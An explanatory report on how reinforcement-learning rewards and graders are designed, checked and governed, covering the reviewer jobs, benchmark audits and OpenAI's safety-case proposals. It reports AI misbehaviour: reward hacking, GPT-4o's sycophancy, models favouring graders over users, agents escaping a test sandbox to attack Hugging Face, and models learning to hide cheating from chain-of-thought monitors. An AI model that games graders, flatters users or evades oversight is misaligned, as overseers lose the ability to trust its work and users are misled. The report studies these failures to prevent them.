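θ′ = θ + α × (slope of the intrinsic return with respect to θ),

where α is the size of the step. The method then changes η in the direction that would have made θ′ score higher on the task metric. By the chain rule, that direction is

(slope of the task metric with respect to θ′) × (slope of θ′ with respect to η).

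Suppose θ is a robot's speed, the task metric is −(θ − 3)², so the ideal speed is 3, and the intrinsic reward is η times the speed. With θ = 1, η = 2 and α = 0.1, the learning step raises the speed to 1.2. At that speed, the slope of the task metric is −2 × (1.2 − 3) = 3.6. Raising η by 1 would have raised the new speed by 0.1, so the meta-gradient is 3.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Because this is positive, the method raises η, which makes the robot's speed increase faster. Once the speed passes 3, the slope becomes negative and η starts to fall.

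The method again uses the task metric as its outside measure and depends on getting some information from it. Without that metric, the second calculation has nothing to improve. If the robot receives a task reward only for reaching a distant goal and never gets there, the measured slope is zero and η does not change. A meta-gradient also covers only a few learning steps unless the designer runs a longer calculation, so it can miss a reward that helps much later.

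### Language models that reward themselves

A language model can also write several answers to a question, grade them and then be trained on its own grades. Anthropic's Constitutional AI did this only in part, because people wrote its principles and supplied the judgements of helpfulness. If the reward comes entirely from the model's own grades, it measures how convincing an answer seems to the model. A mistake that the model cannot recognise gets the same reward as a correct answer, and training makes the mistake more common.

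RF-Agent relies less on self-judgement. The language model's estimate of how good its own reward functions are helps choose which one to develop, but so does the task metric, which has more influence later on. The version of LAPP that Sadikoglu and colleagues tested had no such correction, because they had removed the hand-written reward and left only a language model's preferences. It had the highest accuracy of all the methods on the canter and scored zero on the trot. The preferences could evidently produce a good reward, but the researchers needed the separate measure of accuracy to tell whether they had.

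Majority voting bases the reward on agreement among the model's answers instead of on the model's judgement. The model answers the same question many times, and software treats the most common answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it. This works when the right answer is already the most common one, since training then makes the model give it more consistently.

The same method makes the model worse when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 15. Out of 64 attempts, 29 give 12, 19 give 15, and the other 16 give other numbers. Each answer of 12 receives a reward of 1, and all the others receive 0, including the correct ones. Under GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group, each answer of 12 has an advantage of about +1.10 and each correct answer has about −0.91, so training pushes the model away from the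 correct answer.

Once all 64 attempts agree, learning on that question stops, whether or not the answer is right. A model could earn the maximum reward on every question by always answering 0. A developer can detect this by testing the model on questions it did not train on and comparing its responses with the known answers. Those answers provide an outside measure but do not affect the reward.

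Su and colleagues cite the success of verifiable rewards, which were used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to argue for objectives written in language. But a verifiable reward depends on a known answer or a test that code can run, an outside measure that majority voting lacks.

### Training environments written by models

Language models also help to write the environments and graders that train other language models. In SWE-smith, for example, a model inserts errors into existing software, and the tests that came with the software check whether they have been fixed. If the model also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding could affect both the task and the tests, and the grader would reward solutions that shared it. A developer could look for such misunderstandings by asking a person, or an unrelated model, to solve the task without seeing the tests.

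It is harder to establish how much of this work AI companies now leave to their own models. Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics, but that claim does not cover environments or tests, and they inferred how the leading companies make coding tasks.

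## The skills reward design requires

The skills depend on what the reward is for. A person writing a reward for a walking robot needs to know reinforcement learning and mechanics. Someone writing tasks and graders for a language model mostly needs to know the subject, the software and what current models can do, and some employers don't ask for a background in machine learning.

Most of the evidence comes from what employers say in interviews and job advertisements, so it shows which skills they look for rather than which skills produce better reward functions. Only the small experiments described earlier measured how well people did the work, and all of them used simple simulated tasks.

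### Domain knowledge and prompting

Domain knowledge matters most in the first of the five steps, deciding what counts as success. For a rubric, it also matters most in the third, setting the weights. One founder of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that, for creating tasks, domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine-learning skill. Barber and Denain add that building the environment around a task is mostly engineering.

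Employers look for this knowledge in people from many professions. *Architecture Expert*, a contract role on Job Bank, involves writing tasks about architectural documents, with correct outputs and objective rubrics. On jobRxiv, a job site for scientists, another employer wanted people to design graduate-level problems for a benchmark, test them on leading models and adjust them until the difficulty was right.

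Prompting matters because the prompt has to describe the same goal that the grader checks. Mechanize, which sells coding tasks to AI companies, gives an example in *What working at Mechanize is like*. A prompt told the model to push (upload) its changes to the main branch when it finished. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed the changes to the main branch of that copy. The grader checked only the original, so the model scored zero.

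Mechanize blames this kind of failure on the task's designer. It says the skills its engineers need include reading comprehension and theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else knows and expects). They have to predict how a model will interpret a prompt and which parts of the code it will overlook.

A researcher at a smaller model developer told Barber and Denain that task writers also need product sense, or knowledge of how people use these tools. Without it, a writer could produce a difficult, correctly graded task that no user would need done. OpenAI's job posting *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* similarly calls for people with opinions about what makes an AI agent useful, honest and easy to work with.

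### Building the grader

The second step, turning success into a computable signal, takes software engineering. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) role involves building the graders that define good code. Anthropic asks for strong software engineering skills and deep knowledge of Python, but lists reinforcement learning experience only as an advantage.

Mechanize's graders usually combine tests with a rubric for a model judge, and an engineer has to decide what to check with each. Tests are reliable but can require too much detail in the prompt. If a test sends a program a value named "date", the prompt has to include that name, or a correct program that uses "day" will fail. A model judge could accept either name, but might give the same work different scores.

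The third step requires reasoning about how rewards add up, which most participants in Booth and colleagues' study neglected. Knox and colleagues prefer to analyse the score of a whole run because they find its consequences easier to see than those of a reward for each time step.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model if the designer gives partial credit. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for fixing a bug and 0.05 for every command that runs without an error. An attempt that fixes the bug in ten such commands scores 1.5, but one that runs 40 harmless commands and fixes nothing scores 2. Capping the total bonus at 0.2 ensures that fixing the bug always scores higher, because a failed attempt can then score at most 0.2 and a successful one scores at least 1.

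A designer also has to anticipate how a model could exploit the grader. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model might search for a published solution or look at later versions of the code. Those versions may be stored in the project's history and include the fix, so the designer has to understand version control to see this risk.

Mechanize's *Senior Software Engineer* combines this skill with the fourth step. The engineer has to predict where a model will take shortcuts, and then work out whether a failed attempt was caused by a weakness in the model or a fault in the grader.

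### Judging what models can do

To set the right difficulty, a task writer needs to know roughly where current models fail. Mechanize says new employees' most common mistake is to underestimate coding agents, which are language models that write and run code. These agents can try a fix, see the result and try again many times. The company suggests taking a first idea for a task and making it ten times harder.

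People seem to acquire this knowledge by using models rather than by studying how they work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might be better at finding the limits of current models than an AI researcher. Another thought the best people were probably those who had created benchmarks that others use. The knowledge goes out of date with each new model.

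Mechanize expects each task to be difficult and to come with an explanation of why leading models fail it, based on many recorded attempts. It likes failures that would annoy a real colleague, such as settling an ambiguous design question without asking the people affected, or writing English text directly into a program meant to support several languages.

### Managing other people's task writing

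One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at a model developer had trouble finding people to supervise the contractors. Supervision belongs mainly to the fifth step, because someone has to decide whether each task is good enough to use.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* role combines machine-learning research with project management. The engineer chooses tasks, designs reward signals and manages outside suppliers, including evaluating their reward design. Mercor has advertised for a Strategic Project Associate to find, assess and manage hundreds of experts in fields such as medicine and law. The company looks for experience in consulting, finance or start-ups. A manager with that background would probably have to rely on physicians to judge whether a medical rubric is right.

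### Why robot control is different

Employers in robot control want domain knowledge and machine-learning skill in the same person, so the founder's ranking does not apply there. Humanoid seeks a *Reinforcement Learning Engineer_Locomanipulation* with a master's degree or doctorate, strong experience of reinforcement learning, and experience of running trained policies on real robots. Figure requires its *Reinforcement Learning Engineer* to have a strong background in dynamics and control, and experience of tuning learning algorithms and cost functions. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the algorithm minimises it.

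The difference probably comes from how companies divide the work. Mechanize explains in *Junior Software Engineer* that it builds environments but does not train models, so its customers handle the learning algorithm. At Humanoid, the engineer who designs the reward also builds the simulation, trains the policy and tests it on the robot. If the robot stumbles, that engineer has to work out whether the reward, the simulator or the algorithm is at fault. DeepRacer participants could write rewards without this knowledge because Amazon supplied everything else.

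### Ten job advertisements

The table includes two more roles at companies that supply AI developers. Idler's *Senior Software Engineer* works out what makes a coding task "good" and "fair", which the company says takes philosophical thinking as well as technical skill. Mercor's *Technical Reviewer* checks other people's environments on behalf of an AI company.

| Employer or job site | Title | Duties | Background requested |
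|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research Engineer, Environment Scaling | Choose tasks, design reward signals, manage suppliers, measure the effect on models | Adapting language models or domain expertise; reinforcement learning, reward design or choosing training data |
| Anthropic | Research Engineer, Code RL | Design coding tasks, build graders, run training experiments | Strong software engineering; Python |
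| OpenAI | Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments | Create RL environments, measure models' abilities, help steer large training runs | Machine learning, software, statistics or a related field; practical work with AI systems |
| Mechanize | Senior Software Engineer | Design, grade and refine the most complex tasks | Deep expertise in one area of software; Python; coding agents; no machine learning needed |
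| Mechanize | Junior Software Engineer | Create RL environments | Python; up to two years' experience; no machine learning needed |
| Idler | Senior Software Engineer | Build systems that generate and check coding environments | At least three years' experience |
| Mercor | Technical Reviewer | Review environments, the conditions that end a run, and evaluation methods | Reinforcement learning, computer science or applied AI; experience with RL environments |
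| Job Bank | Architecture Expert | Write tasks, correct outputs and rubrics | Expertise in architecture |
| Humanoid | Reinforcement Learning Engineer | Design rewards and simulations, train policies, test them on robots | Master's or doctorate; reinforcement learning; real robots |
| Figure | Reinforcement Learning Engineer | Train and deploy policies, define performance metrics | Dynamics and control; reinforcement learning algorithms |

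Only the two robotics companies require experience with reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI list reinforcement learning in all three of their roles as either an advantage or one of several acceptable backgrounds. Mechanize says that neither of its roles requires it.

The ten advertisements are a small, non-random sample. All of them mention rewards, graders or environments, and four come from just two companies, Anthropic and Mechanize. Anthropic's two roles and Mechanize's senior one date from April to June 2026. Mechanize's junior role and those at OpenAI and Idler were online in 2026, while the other four are undated and may be older. Advertisements also describe the applicants a company wants, who may differ from the people it hires.

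### How people learn the work

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Sutton and Barto, offers little help with designing rewards. Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in the 2018 edition on designing a reward when no performance metric exists. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding outcomes, and suggest putting any knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's starting policy or starting value estimates instead of the reward. They do not explain how to weigh outcomes against each other, such as a crash against a late arrival.

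Some courses teach more, such as the Pupper labs in Bucharest and at Stanford, but these examples don't show how common such teaching is. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, publishes a guide to RL environments for working engineers. Its section on rewards covers when to give a reward, how to shape it, what to check before giving it and how to protect the score.

Companies also train people themselves. Mercor's *Rubric Academy Fellowship* is a paid 35-hour course that teaches professionals to write prompts with matching rubrics. Those who complete it become eligible for the company's expert projects. New engineers at Mechanize read the company's documentation and start a first task, with daily check-ins. A task usually takes about a week, and every engineer gets feedback on each one.

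Others learn by adapting existing reward functions, as most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed had done. Will Brown argued in a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer that sharing reusable tools saves researchers from repeating earlier work, so more people can try ambitious experiments.

How much people learn on the job probably depends on what they see of the results. A robotics engineer can watch the trained robot. A Mechanize engineer can read how models attempted a task, but the customer trains a model on it. A physician who writes rubrics for a data firm may see neither the attempts nor the trained model.

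### When models write the rewards

Writing code by hand is already becoming less important. Mechanize says its engineers spend most of their time directing coding agents, because people write code too slowly. According to *How we interview software engineers*, the company now puts less weight on recalling technical facts quickly. Candidates have three hours to build a web application, preferably with AI tools, and then spend an hour answering an engineer's questions about the code.

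Mechanize looks for people who notice when a solution works only by accident. Graders can also work only by accident. For example, a test that expects the answer 100 will pass a program that always prints 100. An engineer who accepts a model's grader because it gives the right score on one attempt could miss this flaw.

Choosing weights by hand also matters less in simulated robotics, where systems such as Eureka can search for them. It seems to follow that designers there need less skill at adding up rewards, but only if they can run training many times. Someone who can run it only a few times still has to spot a bad reward in advance.

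Demand seems to be growing for people who can automate the checking, although three job advertisements are thin evidence of a trend. Idler's engineers build software that checks environments for quality and fairness. Anthropic has advertised for someone to build tools that let researchers try new rubrics on small models first, and to develop automatic ways of detecting reward hacking. Another Anthropic role, *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform*, involved automating the most laborious parts of researchers' experiments. Automatic checks are clearly needed if models produce tasks faster than people can read them.

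Domain knowledge will probably remain necessary, though experts may use it differently. If model-written rubrics in other fields depend on reference answers as they did in medicine, experts could spend more time writing those answers and checking the rubrics for mistakes. No study has yet measured this shift.

The effect on management is harder to predict. Automation could reduce the number of contractors a company has to supervise, but Mechanize expects future tasks to be complex enough to need teams of engineers, even as it automates more of the work. At present, a single engineer there takes each task from the first idea to the finished grader.

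## How reward functions are checked and who answers for them

When one engineer writes both a prompt and its grader, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, so someone else has to check for it. Some faults only appear once a model has trained on the task. The grader's author, a second solver, the researchers running the training and, increasingly, other language models each do part of the checking, but it is less clear who is responsible for the result.

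### Solutions that should fail and solutions that should pass

The author can start by writing wrong solutions and confirming that they score 0. For the software library that wrongly rejected 29 February 2000, one wrong solution is a program that makes an exception for that date alone. It could pass all three new tests if they all use the year 2000, but it would still reject 29 February 2400, which is a valid date because every year divisible by 400 is a leap year. A test for 2400 would catch the error. The author should also submit the unchanged library and a version that replaces the tests with a line that always reports success, and confirm that both score 0.

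The opposite check uses correct solutions that look unusual. One programmer might repair the library by rewriting its leap-year rule, and another by calling Python's own calendar functions. Both fixes should score 1. If the second fix fails because a test looks for a particular internal function, the grader is rewarding similarity to the original fix.

A second person then solves the task from the prompt, without seeing the tests or the reference solution. The task's author can't do this well because they already know what the prompt was supposed to mean. If the solver's program does what the prompt asks and still fails, either the prompt omits a requirement or the tests are too strict. The same check works for rubrics. If a second physician writes an answer she would be happy to give a parent and it scores 0.4, the criteria or their weights should be reviewed.

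### When half the rewarded attempts are false

A grader that is right 98% of the time can still give about half its rewards to failed attempts if successes are rare. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at difficult tasks and 2% of them succeed. The grader passes all 200 successes but also wrongly passes 2% of the 9,800 failures, which is 196 attempts. Of the 396 attempts that earn a reward, 196, or 49.5%, are failures.

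| Attempts that truly succeed | False share of rewards if the grader passes 2% of failures | False share if it passes 0.1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

Tests that are too strict make this worse. If the grader also rejects half of the correct solutions, only 100 of them earn a reward, and the share of rewards that go to incorrect solutions rises to 66%.

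Nor does the error rate stay at 2%, because training makes the model repeat whatever fooled the grader.

The researchers running the training should therefore read attempts that earned a high reward. In this example, 50 attempts picked at random from all 10,000 would include about one false success, while 50 picked from the rewarded ones would include about 25. Even if only 5% of the rewards were false, a sample of 50 rewarded attempts would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. The researchers have to find out how each attempt got its score, for instance whether the model fixed the bug or found the published fix in the project's history.

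### Reward and a separate metric

People who read a model's attempts can miss a gradual change. The standard remedy is to periodically evaluate the model with a measure that isn't used in the reward. The figures below are invented for a model that trains on medical rubrics while physicians judge a sample of its answers without seeing the rubrics.

| Training step | Average reward | Answers the physicians accept | Average length |
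|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 41% | 250 words |
| 200 | 0.58 | 55% | 340 words |
| 400 | 0.71 | 60% | 520 words |
| 600 | 0.80 | 52% | 900 words |

The last version had the highest reward, but the physicians preferred the version from step 400, perhaps because answers grew longer during training. A long answer meets more criteria but can make the advice to go to hospital easy to miss. A cheaper check is to train on eight of a rubric's ten criteria and score the other two separately. If the total for the eight keeps rising while the score for the other two falls, the model is probably learning to meet the listed criteria rather than to give good advice.

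Reinforcement learning can change more than a model's style. Apollo Research is a company that tests AI models for signs that they work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what a grader preferred over what the user had asked for.

### Faulty graders in two coding benchmarks

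The best public figures on how often graders are wrong come from benchmarks, which are meant to measure models, not train them. These figures are relevant to training because the benchmark tasks, like many training tasks, come from past changes to public software.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and kept ones that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and another team verified any fault they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

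| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the prompt does not mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the prompt does not ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the prompt, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another problem came from a change that fixed three bugs. The prompt describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

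The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct solutions are one reason a model fails. About 82 of the reviewed problems were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not review the other 362 this way. The selection also made it harder to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

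If the 82 faulty problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But models sometimes solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, because the answers were in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these. In one case, the tests required a setting that the prompt did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

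OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents investigated each one several times, running the tests and inspecting the project, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

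The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. In training, lenient tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones because they reward bad work, whereas strict tests mostly waste computing. The true share of tasks with this fault could be even higher, since nobody checked the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

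*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer's review of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

These rates may not hold for training sets. A developer can discard tasks that its model never solves, which removes many of the over-strict ones, and suppliers of commercial environments may check more carefully. The audits do show how much work careful checking takes. Reviewing each of the 286 flagged tasks five times takes 1,430 reviews. Doing the same for DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks would take more than 123,000, so models will have to do most of the checking at that scale.

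### How a flattering model passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

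An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs ratings 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The order reverses once the thumbs ratings have a weight above about 0.43, although neither signal has changed.

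Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, whose job includes talking to each new model at length, said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user trial than to the testers' impressions, and released the update. It does not name the people who made the decision.

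The trial with users was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, the reward and the ratings used to test it will both overrate flattering answers.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even when the metrics looked good, and added tests for sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, wrote in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that using thumbs-up data, the new signal, was a mistake in principle because nobody understands all the ways it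 can go wrong.

### What models learn from successful cheating

An undetected fault in a grader could affect a model's behavior beyond the task being graded. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training. At about the point where its rate of successful cheating passed 2% of attempts, the model began to do worse on all six of the researchers' tests of misalignment, which means acting against the developer's intentions. Misalignment did not rise in this way in a comparison run that used the same environments but discouraged cheating.

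The researchers had taught the model about the exploits in advance, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often one would learn to unaided. They also found that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when they told the model in the training prompts that exploiting the grader was acceptable. This suggests the harm came less from the exploits themselves than from the model learning to do what it understood to be forbidden.

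A reward can encourage cheating even when the grader catches most of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Knox and two co-authors examined how the test was scored, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on Fortune's reporting. An agent that could not answer a question got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one of the causes of the attack.

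The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and an agent that cheats escapes notice with probability q. If being caught costs nothing, cheating earns q on average, which beats honesty however small q is. If being caught costs c, cheating earns

q − (1 − q)c,

and it stops paying once c is greater than q/(1 − q). When the agent escapes notice 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.12 is enough. At 50% the penalty must be more than 1, and at 90% more than 9. Better detection therefore does more than a larger penalty, since a grader that notices only one cheat in ten would need a penalty nine times the reward.

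Another option is to reward honest failure. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes a summary in which OpenAI said, after the attack, that it was expanding its use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If a pass earns 1 and stopping earns 0.2, a model does better to stop than to cheat with a 10% chance of escaping notice, even if there is no penalty for being caught. But a model with a 15% chance of honestly solving a hard task would also do better to stop. The grader therefore has to distinguish broken tasks from difficult ones, and the benchmark audits show that this can take five engineers.

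Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and it often reveals an intention to cheat. If a grader penalises that intention, the model may learn to stop writing it down, so the reasoning is useful to a person reading high-reward attempts only as long as it does not affect the reward. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI mistakenly gave graders access to this reasoning during part of the training of several models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether the mistake had made the models harder to monitor.

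Rates of reward hacking still differ greatly between finished models. The start-up Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The test does not show which rewards or safeguards produced the difference.

### Recording what a system optimises

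A developer that wants to trace a fault needs a record of what the reward was and why it changed. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed such a record, the Reward Report, in 2022. It describes what the designers want the system to optimise, the assumptions behind that choice, who can influence it, and how they will tell whether it is working. The team updates the report whenever the system changes, because a system that keeps learning from its users can drift from its original description. Their examples included a chatbot, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

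For the April 2025 update, such a report would have listed the thumbs-up signal, the benefit the team expected from it, and the measurement that would show if it had gone wrong. Writing this down might have led someone to notice that there was no test for sycophancy, though it would not have forced anyone to add one.

Under Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must document their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of many openly licensed models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

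The Act does not specify how detailed the description has to be. A company might write that it trains for correct, helpful and safe answers, or it might list every reward signal and its weight. Only the list would have shown a regulator that the balance had shifted in April 2025. A full list would include tens of thousands of graders, so a useful record would probably describe the main types, how the company tests them and how often they are wrong. The public has no right to see the document.

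### Who can stop a training run

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to prepare structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI.

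The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises several proposals that directly concern rewards. The proposals call for developers to review training tasks by hand and with AI agents, set graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and keep automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. They also call for developers to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to stop if the rate passes a fixed threshold.

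Under principles proposed by OpenAI, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the training would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI would also keep track of where it had used each model, including as a grader, so that it could undo the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned.

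This settles the fifth step, approval, more clearly than the process OpenAI described in 2025. A single veto helps when most of the evidence looks good but one person has doubts, as some testers had about GPT-4o. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and a manager whose bonus depends on safety may also be responsible for delivering a model. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

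Disputes over responsibility can also go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. Suing the company seems reasonable, since the contractors who write rubrics rarely know whose model they are training.

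### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can test a released model, but the reward that trained it is almost always secret. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
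| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which employees they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, including those for reward hacking | Six weeks | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
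| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says the assessors can see some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. Apollo and METR come closest to inspecting rewards, because they can compare versions of a model from different points in training. If a kind of misbehaviour becomes more common during training, the reward is a likely cause. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different job, finding out how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as reward hacking and deception. None of the four assessors is assigned to check individual graders.

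Critics say this falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to interview staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Interviews matter because employees can bring up things an outsider would not think to ask about. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI in a separate dispute, objected that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors see (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

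OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects their access to grow. The agreements do protect some of Apollo's independence by letting it publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI can remove confidential details, but Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its conclusions and list the questions it could not answer.

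### Whether affected people should have a say

Most people affected by a reward function have no part in designing or checking it. A pedestrian is exposed to the level of risk a driving program was trained to accept, and a patient may act on an answer from a model trained with a rubric. One argument for consulting these people is fairness, since designers impose risks on them without their agreement. Another is that they know things designers overlook. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten reward functions for driving, and all ten left out at least one outcome people care about.

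OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy episode, and it acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality cannot capture every preference. Thumbs-up buttons give users some influence, but a person who enjoys a flattering answer doesn't necessarily want a flattering assistant. Asking people to discuss how a model should behave, as Anthropic did with its public constitution, gets closer to what they would want after some thought.

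People disagree, and a reward function cannot always represent the disagreement. For example, passengers, pedestrians and a taxi company might rank three styles of driving differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Fast | Careful | Economical |
| Pedestrians | Careful | Economical | Fast |
| Taxi company | Economical | Fast | Careful |

Two of the three groups prefer fast driving to careful, two prefer careful to economical, and two prefer economical to fast. A reward function gives each style a number, so one style has to rank highest, and two of the groups would prefer a different style to that one. Somebody must decide whose view counts for more. One answer would be to give pedestrians a veto over dangerous driving, but that is a moral choice that people can't settle with a voting formula.

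Scale is another obstacle, because nobody can hold a public discussion about each of 24,667 graders. Companies also keep most of them secret from competitors. And people can't be expected to choose weights sensibly when more than half of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues got four numbers wrong.

These objections apply mainly to the second and third steps. Affected people could still help choose the outcomes that matter, judge the behaviour of a trained system and take part in approving it. A panel of pedestrians could rank a dozen recorded drives without reading any code, and engineers could use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the reward with that ranking. The panel would have real influence only if the developer had agreed beforehand to change a reward that failed the comparison.
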